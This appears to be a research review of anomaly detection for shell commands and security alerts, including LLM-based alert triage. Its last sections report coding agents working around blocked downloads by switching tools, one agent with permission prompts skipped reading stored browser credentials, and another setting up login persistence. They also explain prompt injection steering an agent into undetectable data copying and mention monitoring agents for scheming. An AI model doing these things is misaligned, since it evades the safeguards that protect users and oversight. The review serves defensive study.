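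### What the 93.74 percent measures

Li and colleagues tested the method on the 303,628 command lines of the Greenberg collection. They trained on the earliest 90 percent of the commands and split the rest between choosing a threshold and testing. The test set contained each command as the user typed it, labelled normal, and a randomly damaged copy, labelled anomalous, so every labelled anomaly was artificial.

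Always giving the same answer would score 50 percent on such a test. The restoration method scored 93.74 percent, and the others did worse:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restoration | 93.7% |
| LSTM language model | 88.8% |
| GPT language model | 83.5% |
| LogGPT, which uses a top-k rule | 76.5% |
| LogBERT, which predicts hidden tokens | 72.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 67.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | 55.9% |
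| Isolation forest | 46.7% |

The comparison favours the restoration method because it trained on the same kinds of damage as the test contained, while the other methods trained on ordinary commands. The LSTM and GPT models also summed each line's token log probabilities without averaging, so line length affected their scores. Larger models did not help beyond a certain size, and the largest restoration model, with 97 million parameters, did worse than some smaller ones.

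The published precision of 91.73 percent and hit rate of 96.24 percent imply a false alarm rate of about 8.7 percent. This rate is more informative because it comes from real commands that people typed after those in the training data. If 1 command in 10,000 were hostile, and the method caught hostile commands as reliably as damaged ones, only about 0.1 percent of alarms would be true.

Li and colleagues examined the 100 unaltered commands with the highest anomaly scores. They traced the scores to typing errors, random patterns, and directories and arguments that had rarely or never appeared in training, but could not explain a few. One user had typed `rm *.BAK *,CKP`, with a comma in place of a full stop. Another had stopped four programs by listing their process numbers, which the operating system assigns and nobody could predict. A third had run a command in a directory called `art/sculpt`,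 which did not appear in the training data.

Li and colleagues concluded that the model had flagged these commands for valid reasons. The commands were indeed outliers, but the typing errors and process numbers were harmless, and work in a new directory is usually legitimate. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established how the method performs against real attacks.

At a threshold that gave nearly the same hit rate as the main result, the model missed 222 damaged commands, and 45 percent of these had lost tokens. When the researchers included more lines with missing tokens in the training data, the model missed more such lines. Removing an optional argument or a folder from a path often leaves a valid command. An attacker who knows how to use `tar` also types valid commands, so the model may miss those too.

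### Turning commands into points

An embedding represents a command line as a list of numbers, often several hundred, and similar lines should get similar lists. A language model produces one list for each token, and a simple way to combine them is to average them, as Lin, Guo and Chen (2024) did in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*. A separate method then looks for command lines whose lists are unlike the rest.

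Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the normal points vary most. It describes each new point using only those directions, reconstructs the point from that description and measures what is missing:

```
anomaly score = squared distance between the point and its reconstruction
```

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and normal commands lay close to the diagonal line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). The nearest point on that line to (3, 1) is (2, 2), so its score is 1² + 1² = 2. The point (9, 9) is much farther from most commands, but it scores 0 because it lies on the line. The method therefore gives higher scores to unfamiliar combinations of features, but can miss extreme values that occur in familiar proportions.

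A one-class support vector machine flags points outside a boundary around the normal ones. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the points at random places and flags those that end up alone after few splits. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each point and tries to rebuild it. These methods can rank the same commands differently. The ranking also depends on how the language model arranged the points, which is the problem with coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh described.

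Liu and Buford applied such methods to 90 days of shell sessions from more than 15,000 users in an enterprise's production systems. They extracted the commands from raw keystroke records and removed duplicates, which left 1.15 million sessions. They then turned each session into one embedding and averaged the scores from four outlier methods. CrowdStrike's *BERT Embeddings* had described this approach for command lines, mostly from Windows.

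Sessions with more commands and tokens tended to score higher. Liu and Buford attributed this to the complicated and uncommon tasks that people perform in long sessions. A first migration is such a task, and its length alone could raise its score. The researchers had no record of which sessions were attacks, so they could not calculate a hit rate or false alarm rate. They warned that a high score does not always mean suspicious activity.

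Two of the high-scoring sessions that Liu and Buford printed could have been ordinary administrative work. In one, somebody started a temporary web server in a directory of database backups, then changed to a directory called `dbmigration` and downloaded a file from the server. Liu and Buford described this as potential data exfiltration, or theft of data. The directory name suggests a migration, though an intruder could have used the same directory. In the other session, somebody ran a script called `diskwipe.sh` on a group of machines and changed their startup settings. According to the researchers' notes, the script cleared disks before an installation.

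They also trained classifiers on labeled sessions. They labeled a session abnormal if it contained at least three different words from a list of suspicious words, and normal if it contained none. They left out the 335,322 sessions with one or two. The list included `ping`, `who`, `kill`, `curl` and `sudo`, all of which administrators use every day. The best classifier found 99 percent of the "abnormal" sessions with a precision of 79 percent, but these figures mainly measure how well it learned the word list.

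### Label marks and shared attack strings

*AIRTAG* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) also combined embeddings with an outlier method. It used a small language model to embed each log entry and a one-class support vector machine to judge whether the entry was an outlier. It reported 9.0 percent fewer false positives and 16.5 percent more true positives than an earlier system, ATLAS.

When Otsu and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, they found two faults in the test. First, the files still had a plus sign at the end of each malicious line, marking it as malicious. A later stage of AIRTAG was meant to reduce false alarms by removing entries made up of common words, and the file it used to count words contained the marks too. Once the researchers removed the marks, this stage discarded most of the real attacks in the four recordings they checked. The hit rate at its standard setting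 fell below 30 percent.

The other fault was in the attacks. AIRTAG and its successor used the ATLAS data, ten recordings of Windows audit logs, website lookups and browser activity during staged attacks. The same three strings identified the malicious entries in all ten. One of them, the file name `payload.exe`, appeared in 4,422 to 34,963 entries per recording. AIRTAG's language model had trained on a mixture of harmless and malicious entries, so it could learn to separate those strings from everything else. Different real intruders are unlikely to use the same file names.

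This kind of overlap can have the opposite effect on a perplexity detector. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model assigns artificially high probabilities to test sentences it has trained on. A detector that looks for low probabilities would therefore be more likely to miss an attack that was in its training data.

Otsu and colleagues removed the marks, replaced the shared strings in the training data and dropped the faulty stage. AIRTAG still did well on short, carefully prepared log entries, so the faults did not account for all of its performance. It did much worse on long entries with little preparation.

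### Perplexity with a memory

Otsu and colleagues built CAPTAIN to replace it. CAPTAIN scores each log entry by its perplexity, given the entries just before it. One model turns the current entry and the preceding ones into embeddings. A second network selects the parts of the history that are relevant to the current entry and condenses them into a few vectors. Qwen3 then uses these vectors to calculate the entry's perplexity. The researchers trained the whole system only on harmless entries.

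Finally, a filter, in its simplest form a moving average, smooths the scores over time. If one entry scores 9 and its neighbours score 2, averaging over three entries reduces the peak to about 4.3. If several neighbouring entries score 9, the middle ones stay at 9. Smoothing suits the ATLAS data because the attack entries come in long runs. It would remove many false alarms caused by isolated typing errors, but an evening of unfamiliar migration commands would still score high.

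The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack entry scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The averages over the ten recordings were:

| Log entries | AIRTAG | CAPTAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Short and carefully prepared, up to 32 tokens | 0.958 | 0.983 |
| The same entries, up to 64 tokens | 0.798 | 0.961 |
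| Long and barely prepared, up to 512 tokens | 0.684 | 0.929 |

On the long entries, smoothing raised CAPTAIN's average from 0.889 to 0.929. Including earlier entries helped less. In a separate comparison, the average was 0.866 with no earlier entries, 0.886 with one and 0.871 with nine.

A detector with an AUC of 0.929 may still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose that 7 percent of harmless entries scored higher than every attack and the other 93 percent scored lower than every attack. The AUC would be 0.93, but the detector could not catch any attack without also flagging at least 7 percent of harmless entries. If 1 entry in 10,000 were an attack, at most about 0.14 percent of the flagged entries would be attacks. The real scores may be distributed more favourably, but we can't tell from the AUC alone.

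The average also doesn't show that CAPTAIN failed on one recording, S2. Its AUC for the long entries there was about 0.25, so a harmless entry scored higher than an attack entry in roughly three comparisons out of four. Otsu and colleagues reported this as 0.746 because reversing the scores would separate the two groups. But someone running the detector would need to know which entries were attacks before deciding to reverse the scores. With the original value, CAPTAIN's average is 0.88. AIRTAG's average falls from 0.684 to 0.64 when its two reversed results are also restored to their original values.

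The cause was harmless activity that the model had not seen before. More than half of the entries in S2 were of kinds that were rare in the training recordings. For example, 146,629 entries recorded a change of audit policy, while each of the three training recordings had fewer than 80 such entries. Many of the unfamiliar entries also contained long, random-looking strings, which are hard to predict even for a model trained on the same kind of entry.

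CAPTAIN had an AUC of 0.979 on the same recording when the entries were short and carefully prepared. The preparation probably removed many of the random-looking strings, much as ignoring process numbers would have prevented some of the false alarms in the Greenberg data. This suggests that the form of the entries, rather than their novelty, caused part of the problem in S2. However, such preparation can also discard evidence of an attack, which may appear anywhere in a long entry.

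Otsu and colleagues note that a model trained only on harmless logs can also flag operational updates and changes in workload. They suggest adjusting the threshold, updating the model or asking people for feedback. Adjusting the threshold and updating the model both face the problem Lane and Brodley met, because neither by itself shows whether the new behaviour is legitimate.

### Harmless commands that resemble attacks

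Windows attackers often use tools already on the machine, a practice defenders call living off the land. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for such attacks on 100 commands. Fifty came from published reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure. The other 50 were harmless commands from company logs that used the same tools, such as `reg query`, which reads Windows settings.

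SENTINEL classified 92 of the 100 commands correctly. It caught 94 percent of the malicious commands and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 84.8 to 96.5 percent for its accuracy, and noted that about a quarter of the malicious commands resembled ones in the training data.

This result is mostly not a test of anomaly detection, because SENTINEL trained on 4,934 commands labelled as harmless or malicious. It combines a language model with a network that examines individual characters, another that relates up to five commands from the same hour, and an autoencoder that looks for anomalies. Leaving out the autoencoder changed the accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

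The autoencoder's own threshold flagged about 5 percent of harmless commands by design. Shoeb and colleagues estimated that this rate would cause thousands of alarms a day in a large organisation, and recommended it only as an optional aid for analysts.

Their results also show how much the false-alarm rate depends on which harmless commands are tested. On ordinary validation data, SENTINEL classified 99.43 percent of commands correctly. It made about six errors in 1,058 commands, so at most 0.6 percent of the harmless ones raised a false alarm. Among harmless commands that used the attackers' tools, 10 percent did, though this rests on only five errors. Administrators use these tools whenever they reorganise a system, so the higher rate is probably closer to what they would experience during unfamiliar work.

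A model could also reach high accuracy on the validation data while missing attacks, because harmless commands outnumbered malicious ones there by 15 to 1. BERT, a standard language model, was 99.29 percent accurate on that data but caught only 58 percent of the Volt Typhoon commands.

### What planted anomalies can show about new work

Tests with randomly damaged commands measure whether a detector notices that a line is malformed or out of place. That ability is useful for catching mistakes, and perhaps for catching an intruder who doesn't know the system. These tests cannot measure whether the detector distinguishes an attack from administrative work it hasn't seen before, because both normally consist of valid commands that somebody chose for a purpose.

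Staged attacks give better evidence about the hit rate, as long as the training data do not contain the file names and addresses used in those attacks. The false alarm rate depends on the harmless commands in the test, which usually get less attention.

Some standard test data contain almost no new harmless behaviour. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) examined HDFS, a widely used collection of logs from a distributed file system. The collection has 575,061 sessions but only 29 kinds of event. When each session is reduced to a count of each kind of event, 99.96 percent of sessions are identical to at least one other. The share is 89 percent for windows of 100 lines in BGL, a collection of supercomputer logs. A detector could have a very low false alarm rate on HDFS and still flag every migration, because HDFS contains nothing like one.

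The most relevant evidence here comes from the test data that nobody planted. Li and colleagues' later commands had a false alarm rate of nearly 9 percent, and new directories and arguments were among the main causes. In the S2 recording, new but legitimate log entries scored as more anomalous than staged attacks. Neither test separated new tasks from other unusual but harmless activity, so neither gives a false alarm rate for new administrative tasks alone.

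A direct test would remove one kind of legitimate task, such as database migration, from the training data, then measure how many migrations the detector flagged and how many thefts that used the same tools. None of the scores in this section could distinguish an administrator from a thief who typed the same commands in the same order.

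## What the outliers in production command logs turned out to be

Researchers have also ranked commands from large production systems by how unusual they are and examined the highest-ranked ones. No one had planted attacks in these logs. The outliers included some attacks, but so many were harmless that the researchers stopped relying on rarity alone.

### A port scan and a long list of file names

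Lin and colleagues used command lines from about 100,000 machines in a production cloud service. They trained a language model on 30 million lines from the first week of May 2022 and tested it on 10 million from the last three days of the month. The model learned to fill in hidden words, such as the name of the program in a line that downloads a script and runs it. They turned each test line into an embedding and used the embedding's reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

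One of the ten highest scores among the 10 million lines belonged to this command, in which an asterisk replaces the address:

```
masscan * -p 0-65535
```

The command tries every port (a numbered entry point for network connections) on another computer. Lin and colleagues counted this as a success because intruders scan ports to find services they can attack. Security staff also scan their own networks, however.

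Other high scores came from harmless commands. One used `mv` to move a very large number of files with complicated names, and another used `echo` to print a long string of meaningless text. These outliers remained even though Lin and colleagues had already removed lines with invalid syntax or misspelt program names, such as `dcoker` for `docker`. They called the number of harmless outliers "non-negligible" but gave no percentage.

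Their examples also leave open how much novel administration, which is harder to dismiss, was among the outliers.

### Adding labels

Lin and colleagues concluded that the model needed some information about attacks. They took labels from a commercial intrusion detection product and used them in several ways:

- Reconstruction tuning changed the embeddings so that labelled intrusions had high reconstruction errors and other commands had low ones.
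- Retrieval scored each command by its similarity to the nearest labelled intrusion.
- A classifier learned to predict the label from the embedding of a single command.
- A second classifier received three consecutive commands from the same user.

The three-command version can catch an intruder who downloads a file under the name `python` and then runs `python`. Either command could look ordinary on its own.

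The researchers wanted to know whether these methods could find attacks that the commercial product had missed. They took each method's highest-scoring commands that the product had not flagged, and measured how many were real intrusions:

| Method | Precision in the top 100 | Precision in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction tuning | 98.4% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval | 97.0% | 56.9% |
| Classifier, one command | 100% | 94.9% |
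| Classifier, three commands | 100% | 99.8% |

The classifiers did very well, but they had learned to flag what one product labeled as an attack, and no longer flagged commands simply for being unusual. The published examples of new detections closely resemble attacks the product already detected. For instance, the product caught an encoded script launched through `java` but missed a similar one launched through `python3`.

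The test set also contained each distinct command only once. This stops a few common threats from dominating the results, but a harmless command that runs a thousand times a day, if wrongly flagged, counts as one false alarm instead of a thousand. Removing duplicates also left different numbers of samples in the one-command and three-command tests, so the gap between 94.9 and 99.8 percent is only a rough measure of how much context helped.

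Lin and colleagues also lowered the one-command classifier's threshold until it caught nearly everything the product had caught. Its precision was then 83.2 percent for new detections and 99.4 percent overall. These figures imply that the product had already found about 96 percent of the flagged commands, and the researchers assumed those were all correct. The share of all attacks that the classifier caught is unknown, because nobody counted the attacks that both it and the product missed.

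### Harmless outliers as training examples

Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, described a larger search at the security company Sophos. In January 2025 they collected about 50 million unique command lines a day and looked for outliers with three methods, including an isolation forest and principal component analysis. They removed near-duplicates and used OpenAI's language model o3-mini to label each remaining outlier as harmless or malicious.

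The outliers proved most useful as examples of harmless commands. A classifier usually learns what is harmless from common, simple commands, because these are easy to label in large numbers. It may then mistake a complicated but legitimate command for an attack. Adding rare harmless commands to its training data can correct this.

Gelman and Bergeron tested the idea on commands that experts had labelled, partly from investigations of real incidents. They started from two sets of training data, one with labels from several sources, including customer investigations, and one with labels only from hand-written patterns. They also tried a cheaper search that sampled 4 million unique commands a day. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

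| Training data | No outliers added | Outliers from the cheaper search | Outliers from the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from several sources | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Labels from hand-written patterns | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The largest gain is impressive, but the method helped much less when the original labels came from hand-written patterns. AUC also doesn't measure how many false alarms a customer would receive. The same six classifiers all scored above 0.997 on commands from the three weeks after the training period, so an ordinary test would have missed the weakness that the expert-labelled commands exposed.

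Sophos analysts checked a full week of o3-mini's labels and found that nearly 100 percent of the "harmless" labels were correct. This justifies using the labels as training data, but it isn't strong evidence that o3-mini can recognize attacks. If attacks were rare among the outliers, a program that labeled every outlier harmless would be right about as often.

Neither Gelman and Bergeron's article nor the abstract of their Black Hat talk, *Anomaly Detection Betrayed Us, so We Gave It a New Job* (2025), gives the share of outliers that were malicious. They write that their success did not depend on finding malicious commands among the outliers. Sophos sells detection products and has built the method into its production system, so it has an interest in presenting the results favorably. The results depend on private data, so outsiders can't easily check them.

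The idea of using outliers to improve a classifier is a few years older. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) used command lines from computers running Microsoft's security software. It selected unusual commands and commands the classifier classified with low confidence, had them labelled, and added them to the training data.

### Thousands of first times a day

Login records give a rough idea of how small the malicious share can be. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several detectors on 58 days of real logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The log also includes activity by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test its defences.

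Detectors that looked for new behaviour, such as a user's first login to a particular machine, raised 32,000 signals a day. Canale counted 169 red-team cases. If each case caused one signal and the daily rate held for all 58 days, about 1 signal in 11,000 came from the red team. The real share could be higher, because one case can cause several signals. The red team's logins looked like millions of legitimate first-time logins, and with a limit of 100 false alarms a day, Canale's detectors found red-team activity only once.

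A program's first appearance is a useful clue only where new programs are uncommon. In a simulated company, Canale varied how often people installed new software. His system gave a warning less weight the more often its rule fired. When employees introduced 300 harmless new programs a day, the system caught 5 percent of the attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70 percent.

Anomaly detection may work better with more context. *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo, 2025) describes a contextual anomaly detector that Google uses to look for malicious insiders among billions of events a day. The paper reports that this has been successful, though the detector is not specific to command lines.

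### From an anomaly to a useful report

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson anticipated many of these difficulties in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to explain why machine learning methods that worked well in other fields had done so poorly in network intrusion detection.

Part of their answer was that outlier detection is harder than ordinary classification. According to Stanford's lecture slides on the argument, a classifier learns from many examples of each class and only has to tell them apart, while an outlier detector has examples of almost nothing but normal behaviour and so needs a perfect model of it. Machine learning is better at finding similar things, as when a shop recommends products that customers often buy together. It should therefore be better at finding variants of known attacks than entirely new ones. Lin and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since their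 classifiers found a `python3` version of an attack that the commercial product recognized in `java`.

Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap, which UC Riverside's lecture slides define as the gap between a detector's results and "their operational interpretation". The port scan in the cloud logs had a reconstruction error of about 230. From that number, an analyst can tell that the command is unlike most others, but not what it does, whether anybody authorised it or how to respond. *DefendCLI* (2025) makes the same criticism of tools that trace how programs and files affect one another. The anomalies these tools report may not be false alarms, but they often provide no definite evidence of an intrusion.

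Errors also do more harm in security than in shopping. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack may do far more damage.

Much of this burden falls on security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) write that analysts may process tens of thousands of alerts a day. The first analyst to see an alert either closes it or passes it on for deeper investigation, and a closed alert may never be looked at again. Earlier studies they cite found that analysts missed attacks and became fatigued as the number of alerts rose.

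Many of the alerts are benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. The first database migration could be an example. AI coding agents are a newer source of benign triggers, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026). An analyst must check the local circumstances before dismissing one.

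Analysts have been slow to adopt machine learning as a remedy. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of analysts' views of security alarms, found that only 10 percent of the participating centres used monitoring tools based on AI or machine learning. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure and a survey in which such tools were a leading source of dissatisfaction.

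### Rarity first, meaning second

Two-stage systems are designed to close the semantic gap. A detector that needs little compute first estimates how rare each event is in normal use and selects a small number of unusual ones. A language model then examines these events in context to assess whether they belong to an attack. Its training data include descriptions of how attackers behave, so it can add some of the information that a rarity score lacks.

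The design also limits the hit rate, because both stages have to flag an attack. A backup operator's usual command may never reach the second stage, even when he uses it to steal data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, built a system of this kind called SHIELD:

1. A small model trained on harmless events scores each new event, and SHIELD keeps at most three half-hour periods with high scores.
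2. A language model picks out suspicious command lines from those periods.
3. SHIELD gathers up to 500 events connected to those commands, along with a record of how often the same commands appeared in normal use.
4. The language model uses this material to identify the malicious files, programs and addresses, and writes an account of the attack.

The written account answers part of Sommer and Paxson's objection, since an analyst can read what supposedly happened and check the evidence. Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD on recordings of staged attacks. These are four of the results, counted in items such as files, programs and network addresses:

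| Recording | Malicious items found | Malicious items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 15 | 32 | 0 |
| THEIA | 68 | 55 | 3 |
| TRACE | 723 | 33 | 3 |
| WIN10 | 29 | 107 | 42 |

SHIELD raised very few false alarms in the first three recordings, given that they contain hundreds of thousands or millions of harmless items. The tradeoff is that it missed many malicious items, although finding some of them may be enough to alert an analyst to the attack. In WIN10, where three attacks overlapped, most of the items SHIELD flagged were harmless.

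In one of SHIELD's mistakes, the language model judged a harmless program malicious because somebody had downloaded it with `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often use to download malicious programs. The model had no information about why the person had downloaded it.

In preliminary tests before they built SHIELD, Sun and colleagues also found that language models tended to label normal but less common behaviour as malicious when a log contained no sign of an attack. SHIELD's record of normal commands is meant to counter this, and removing it made false alarms surge. But real logs usually contain no attack, so a good test would also include many days without one.

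### Attacks that disappear with the false alarms

A language model can also dismiss alarms that it should keep open. Canale tested this in his simulated company, which included product launches, incident response and other legitimate work that resembled attacks. The first stage combined warnings about the same person or machine and gave less weight to common warnings. A language model then selected which of the resulting alerts to close.

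| | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but at least 31 percent of the attacks disappeared with them.

Most of the false alarms left after the language model's review were the difficult kind, caused by legitimate work that resembled an attack. The day-and-a-half test produced 49 false alarms before that review, 24 of them from such work. After Gemini 4 closed the alarms it classified as harmless, five false alarms remained, four of them from such work. The numbers are small, but they fit the distinction between benign oddities and novel administration.

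Canale then sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if it reported high confidence. In three new simulations with an improved first stage, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 lost none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it lost four attacks.

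The limits on the model did not help with unfamiliar attacks, which are the main reason to use an anomaly detector. The system caught 88 percent of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17 percent of other attacks. Attacks were also far more common than in a real company, at about 49 a day among 200 employees, so a much larger share of a real security team's alarms would be false.

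### How much a language model should check

Tsegai and colleagues examined more closely why language models dismiss real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded activity in which rules, rather than an anomaly detector, had raised the alerts. Five methods based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, could search the logs before deciding what to do with each of 1,247 alerts. The best method still dismissed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

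Failed searches contributed to the wrongly dismissed alerts. One method dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to review its own decision did not help. In one method, the review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones.

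The researchers therefore built a system called AIDA, in which a separate copy of the model challenges each proposed decision and another makes the final decision. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on to analysts. It missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and passed on 18.4 percent of all alerts.

This improvement is large, but the test was easier than it looks. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Forwarding only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2 percent of attack alerts and raised no false alarms, though nobody would have known this beforehand. The sample contains few cases where the same kind of alert could be either harmless or malicious. Only two of the attack alerts involved using `sudo` to gain more privileges.

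Newer models can do very well on small, balanced tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly and made no mistakes on the 50 harmless ones. A model that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless alerts would still have about an 8 percent chance of getting all 50 right, so a security team would need a much larger test to know how many false alarms to expect.

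### A production system that starts with suspicion

Momeni and colleagues describe a two-stage system that has worked in production at Google. Its first stage uses deliberately loose signature rules for particular kinds of attack, rather than looking for rare commands. One such attack is the reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. The rules also flag many harmless commands, and the second stage, a classifier, removes most of them.

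The system receives about 250 billion events a day. For reverse shells, the loose rules reduce these to 70,000, and the classifier reduces those to five. After removing duplicates, the system sends analysts an average of 0.48 cases a day.

The classifier is much simpler than the language models in the other systems. It counts short sequences of words and did as well as more complicated models that used embeddings. A large language model would have been too expensive to run on so many events, but Momeni and colleagues used one to generate 20,000 training examples for each kind of attack. Many of the harmless examples closely resemble attacks. For example, a command that only tests whether a port is open can look much like one that gives an attacker control through that port.

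The system also learns from analysts' decisions. Momeni and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with one that they retrained every day on the latest decisions, using a year of distinct command lines:

| | Real attacks flagged | Harmless commands flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 43 | 107 | 29% |
| Retrained classifier | 53 | 30 | 64% |

Once an analyst has found that an unfamiliar command belongs to a new monitoring tool, retraining can teach the classifier to ignore similar commands. But an analyst still has to investigate the first case, and a mistaken decision can teach the classifier to ignore an attack. An attack that matches none of the loose rules never reaches the classifier, however unusual its commands are.

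## What has been measured when AI agents issue the commands

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run commands on developers' computers to install software, test programs and diagnose failures. Some of these commands trigger rules that security companies wrote to stop intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes seven days of such alarms on customers' Windows computers in June 2026.

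### Harmless work by attackers' methods

Sophos uses blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it. It grouped the alarms that agents set off by the attacker's goal that each rule addresses, and counted machines rather than single alarms:

| Attacker's goal | Share of blocking alarms | Share of silent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (reaching stored passwords and login tokens) | 56.2% | At most 10% |
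| Execution (running suspicious code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (contacting a machine that could send instructions) | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

One rule, which blocks programs that decrypt login data saved in a web browser, accounted for 42.6 percent of the credential-access alarms. In one example, the program was an add-on that lets an agent operate a browser. Sophos thought this activity was almost certainly harmless, but that blocking it was right.

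Sophos had written another rule more than five years earlier to catch malicious scripts that disguised their text with a particular formatting trick, and agents now write scripts with similar formatting. These alarms came from the form of the command, so Sophos could reduce them by adjusting the rule.

The download of a Python installer is harder to deal with. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tried to fetch the installer from Python's official website with a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. The agent tried several variations, then switched to a second built-in tool ten minutes after the first attempt. Sophos blocked that too. Sophos notes that switching methods after a failure used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. An analyst who saw only the sequence of blocked attempts would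 have good reason to suspect an intruder, although the download address is evidence against one.

Some of the other activity would worry an analyst whether a person or an agent was behind it. One agent, started with a setting that skips permission requests, closed the browser's processes, ran a script that read the browser's saved credentials, and listed the credentials stored in Windows. Another agent tried to make a script run every time the user logged in, and Sophos could not confirm why.

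These figures don't measure how unusual the commands were, because the alarms came from signature rules rather than a learned profile. They also give no false alarm rate. The 56.2 percent is a share of alarms, so it doesn't show how often agents' commands set off a rule. Sophos calls the data a first look and writes that the change in what its rules catch is "not large yet".

In July 2026 the security company Elastic investigated a case that stayed ambiguous even after a close look. On a developer's Mac, shells that Claude Code had started did the following:

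- They sent a user name and password to a temporary web address and downloaded figures on spending.
- They opened a tunnel, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address without any change to the firewall.
- They installed background programs that macOS restarts automatically, to keep the tunnel open and check that it worked.

Elastic found that the records fitted either an intruder who wanted lasting access to the laptop or a developer who had built a small dashboard with an agent's help and wanted to reach it from elsewhere. It recommended treating the activity as serious, since it could expose the laptop to the internet in either case, but did not call it confirmed malware.

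Several of Elastic's rules fired on parts of this sequence, but none covered all of it. The rule that records any program started by an AI tool was of little use alone, because it fires on routine commands such as `git status`. It also fired when a command read Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store, which is documented behaviour. Elastic advised analysts to reconstruct the whole session and not to close an alarm just because a trusted agent started the commands.

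### An agent and its behavioural twin

A company might give agents their own profile, so that a detector compares an agent's commands with those of other agents. The company would first have to know which commands came from an agent. Some agents are commercial products with recognizable names, but others are short scripts that employees write themselves. Canale and Soulis (2026) asked in *Detecting Shadow AI* whether such agents can be identified from their behaviour alone.

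Their argument uses what they call a behavioural twin. One script keeps a connection to a language model open and passes commands to a shell. Its twin connects to another online service instead, such as a catalogue of software packages. The twin starts the same processes, holds the same kind of connection and runs commands at the same times, but it is ordinary automation. A detector that uses only those features must give both scripts the same score, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on its twin.

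Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, three twins and six other harmless workloads, and ran each of them five times on one Windows computer. They compared two simple behavioural rules with their own program, Agent Detector, which also checks whether the service at the other end belongs to an AI provider:

| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other harmless workloads flagged, of 6 |
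|---|---|---|---|
| Script with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The other workload that both rules flagged was `npm install`, a command that developers use to add software packages to a project.

The perfect score for Agent Detector is weaker evidence than it looks, because Canale and Soulis changed two of its rules after seeing mistakes on this same test, and it missed two of the 12 agents in two of five runs. The behavioural rules were also very simple, and the test included no detector that measured timing. Such a detector might separate real agents from real automation, because a language model streams its answer in small pieces and an agent tends to run a command just after the answer ends.

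The agents and the twins in this experiment were all harmless, so it tested whether a program is an agent, not whether it is dangerous. The same argument applies to attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If those instructions lead the agent to archive the database directory and copy it to another machine, the commands can be identical to the ones it would run for a migration, and a detector that sees only the commands cannot tell the two apart. Helman and Liepins proved the general version of this limit in 1993, and knowing that an agent ran the commands does not remove it.

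### A thousand alerts among tens of millions of runs

How much false alarms matter depends on how often agents do something seriously wrong. In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from five months of monitoring the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the company had checked tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and grave cases such as an agent consistently scheming against its users. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* gives the same counts.

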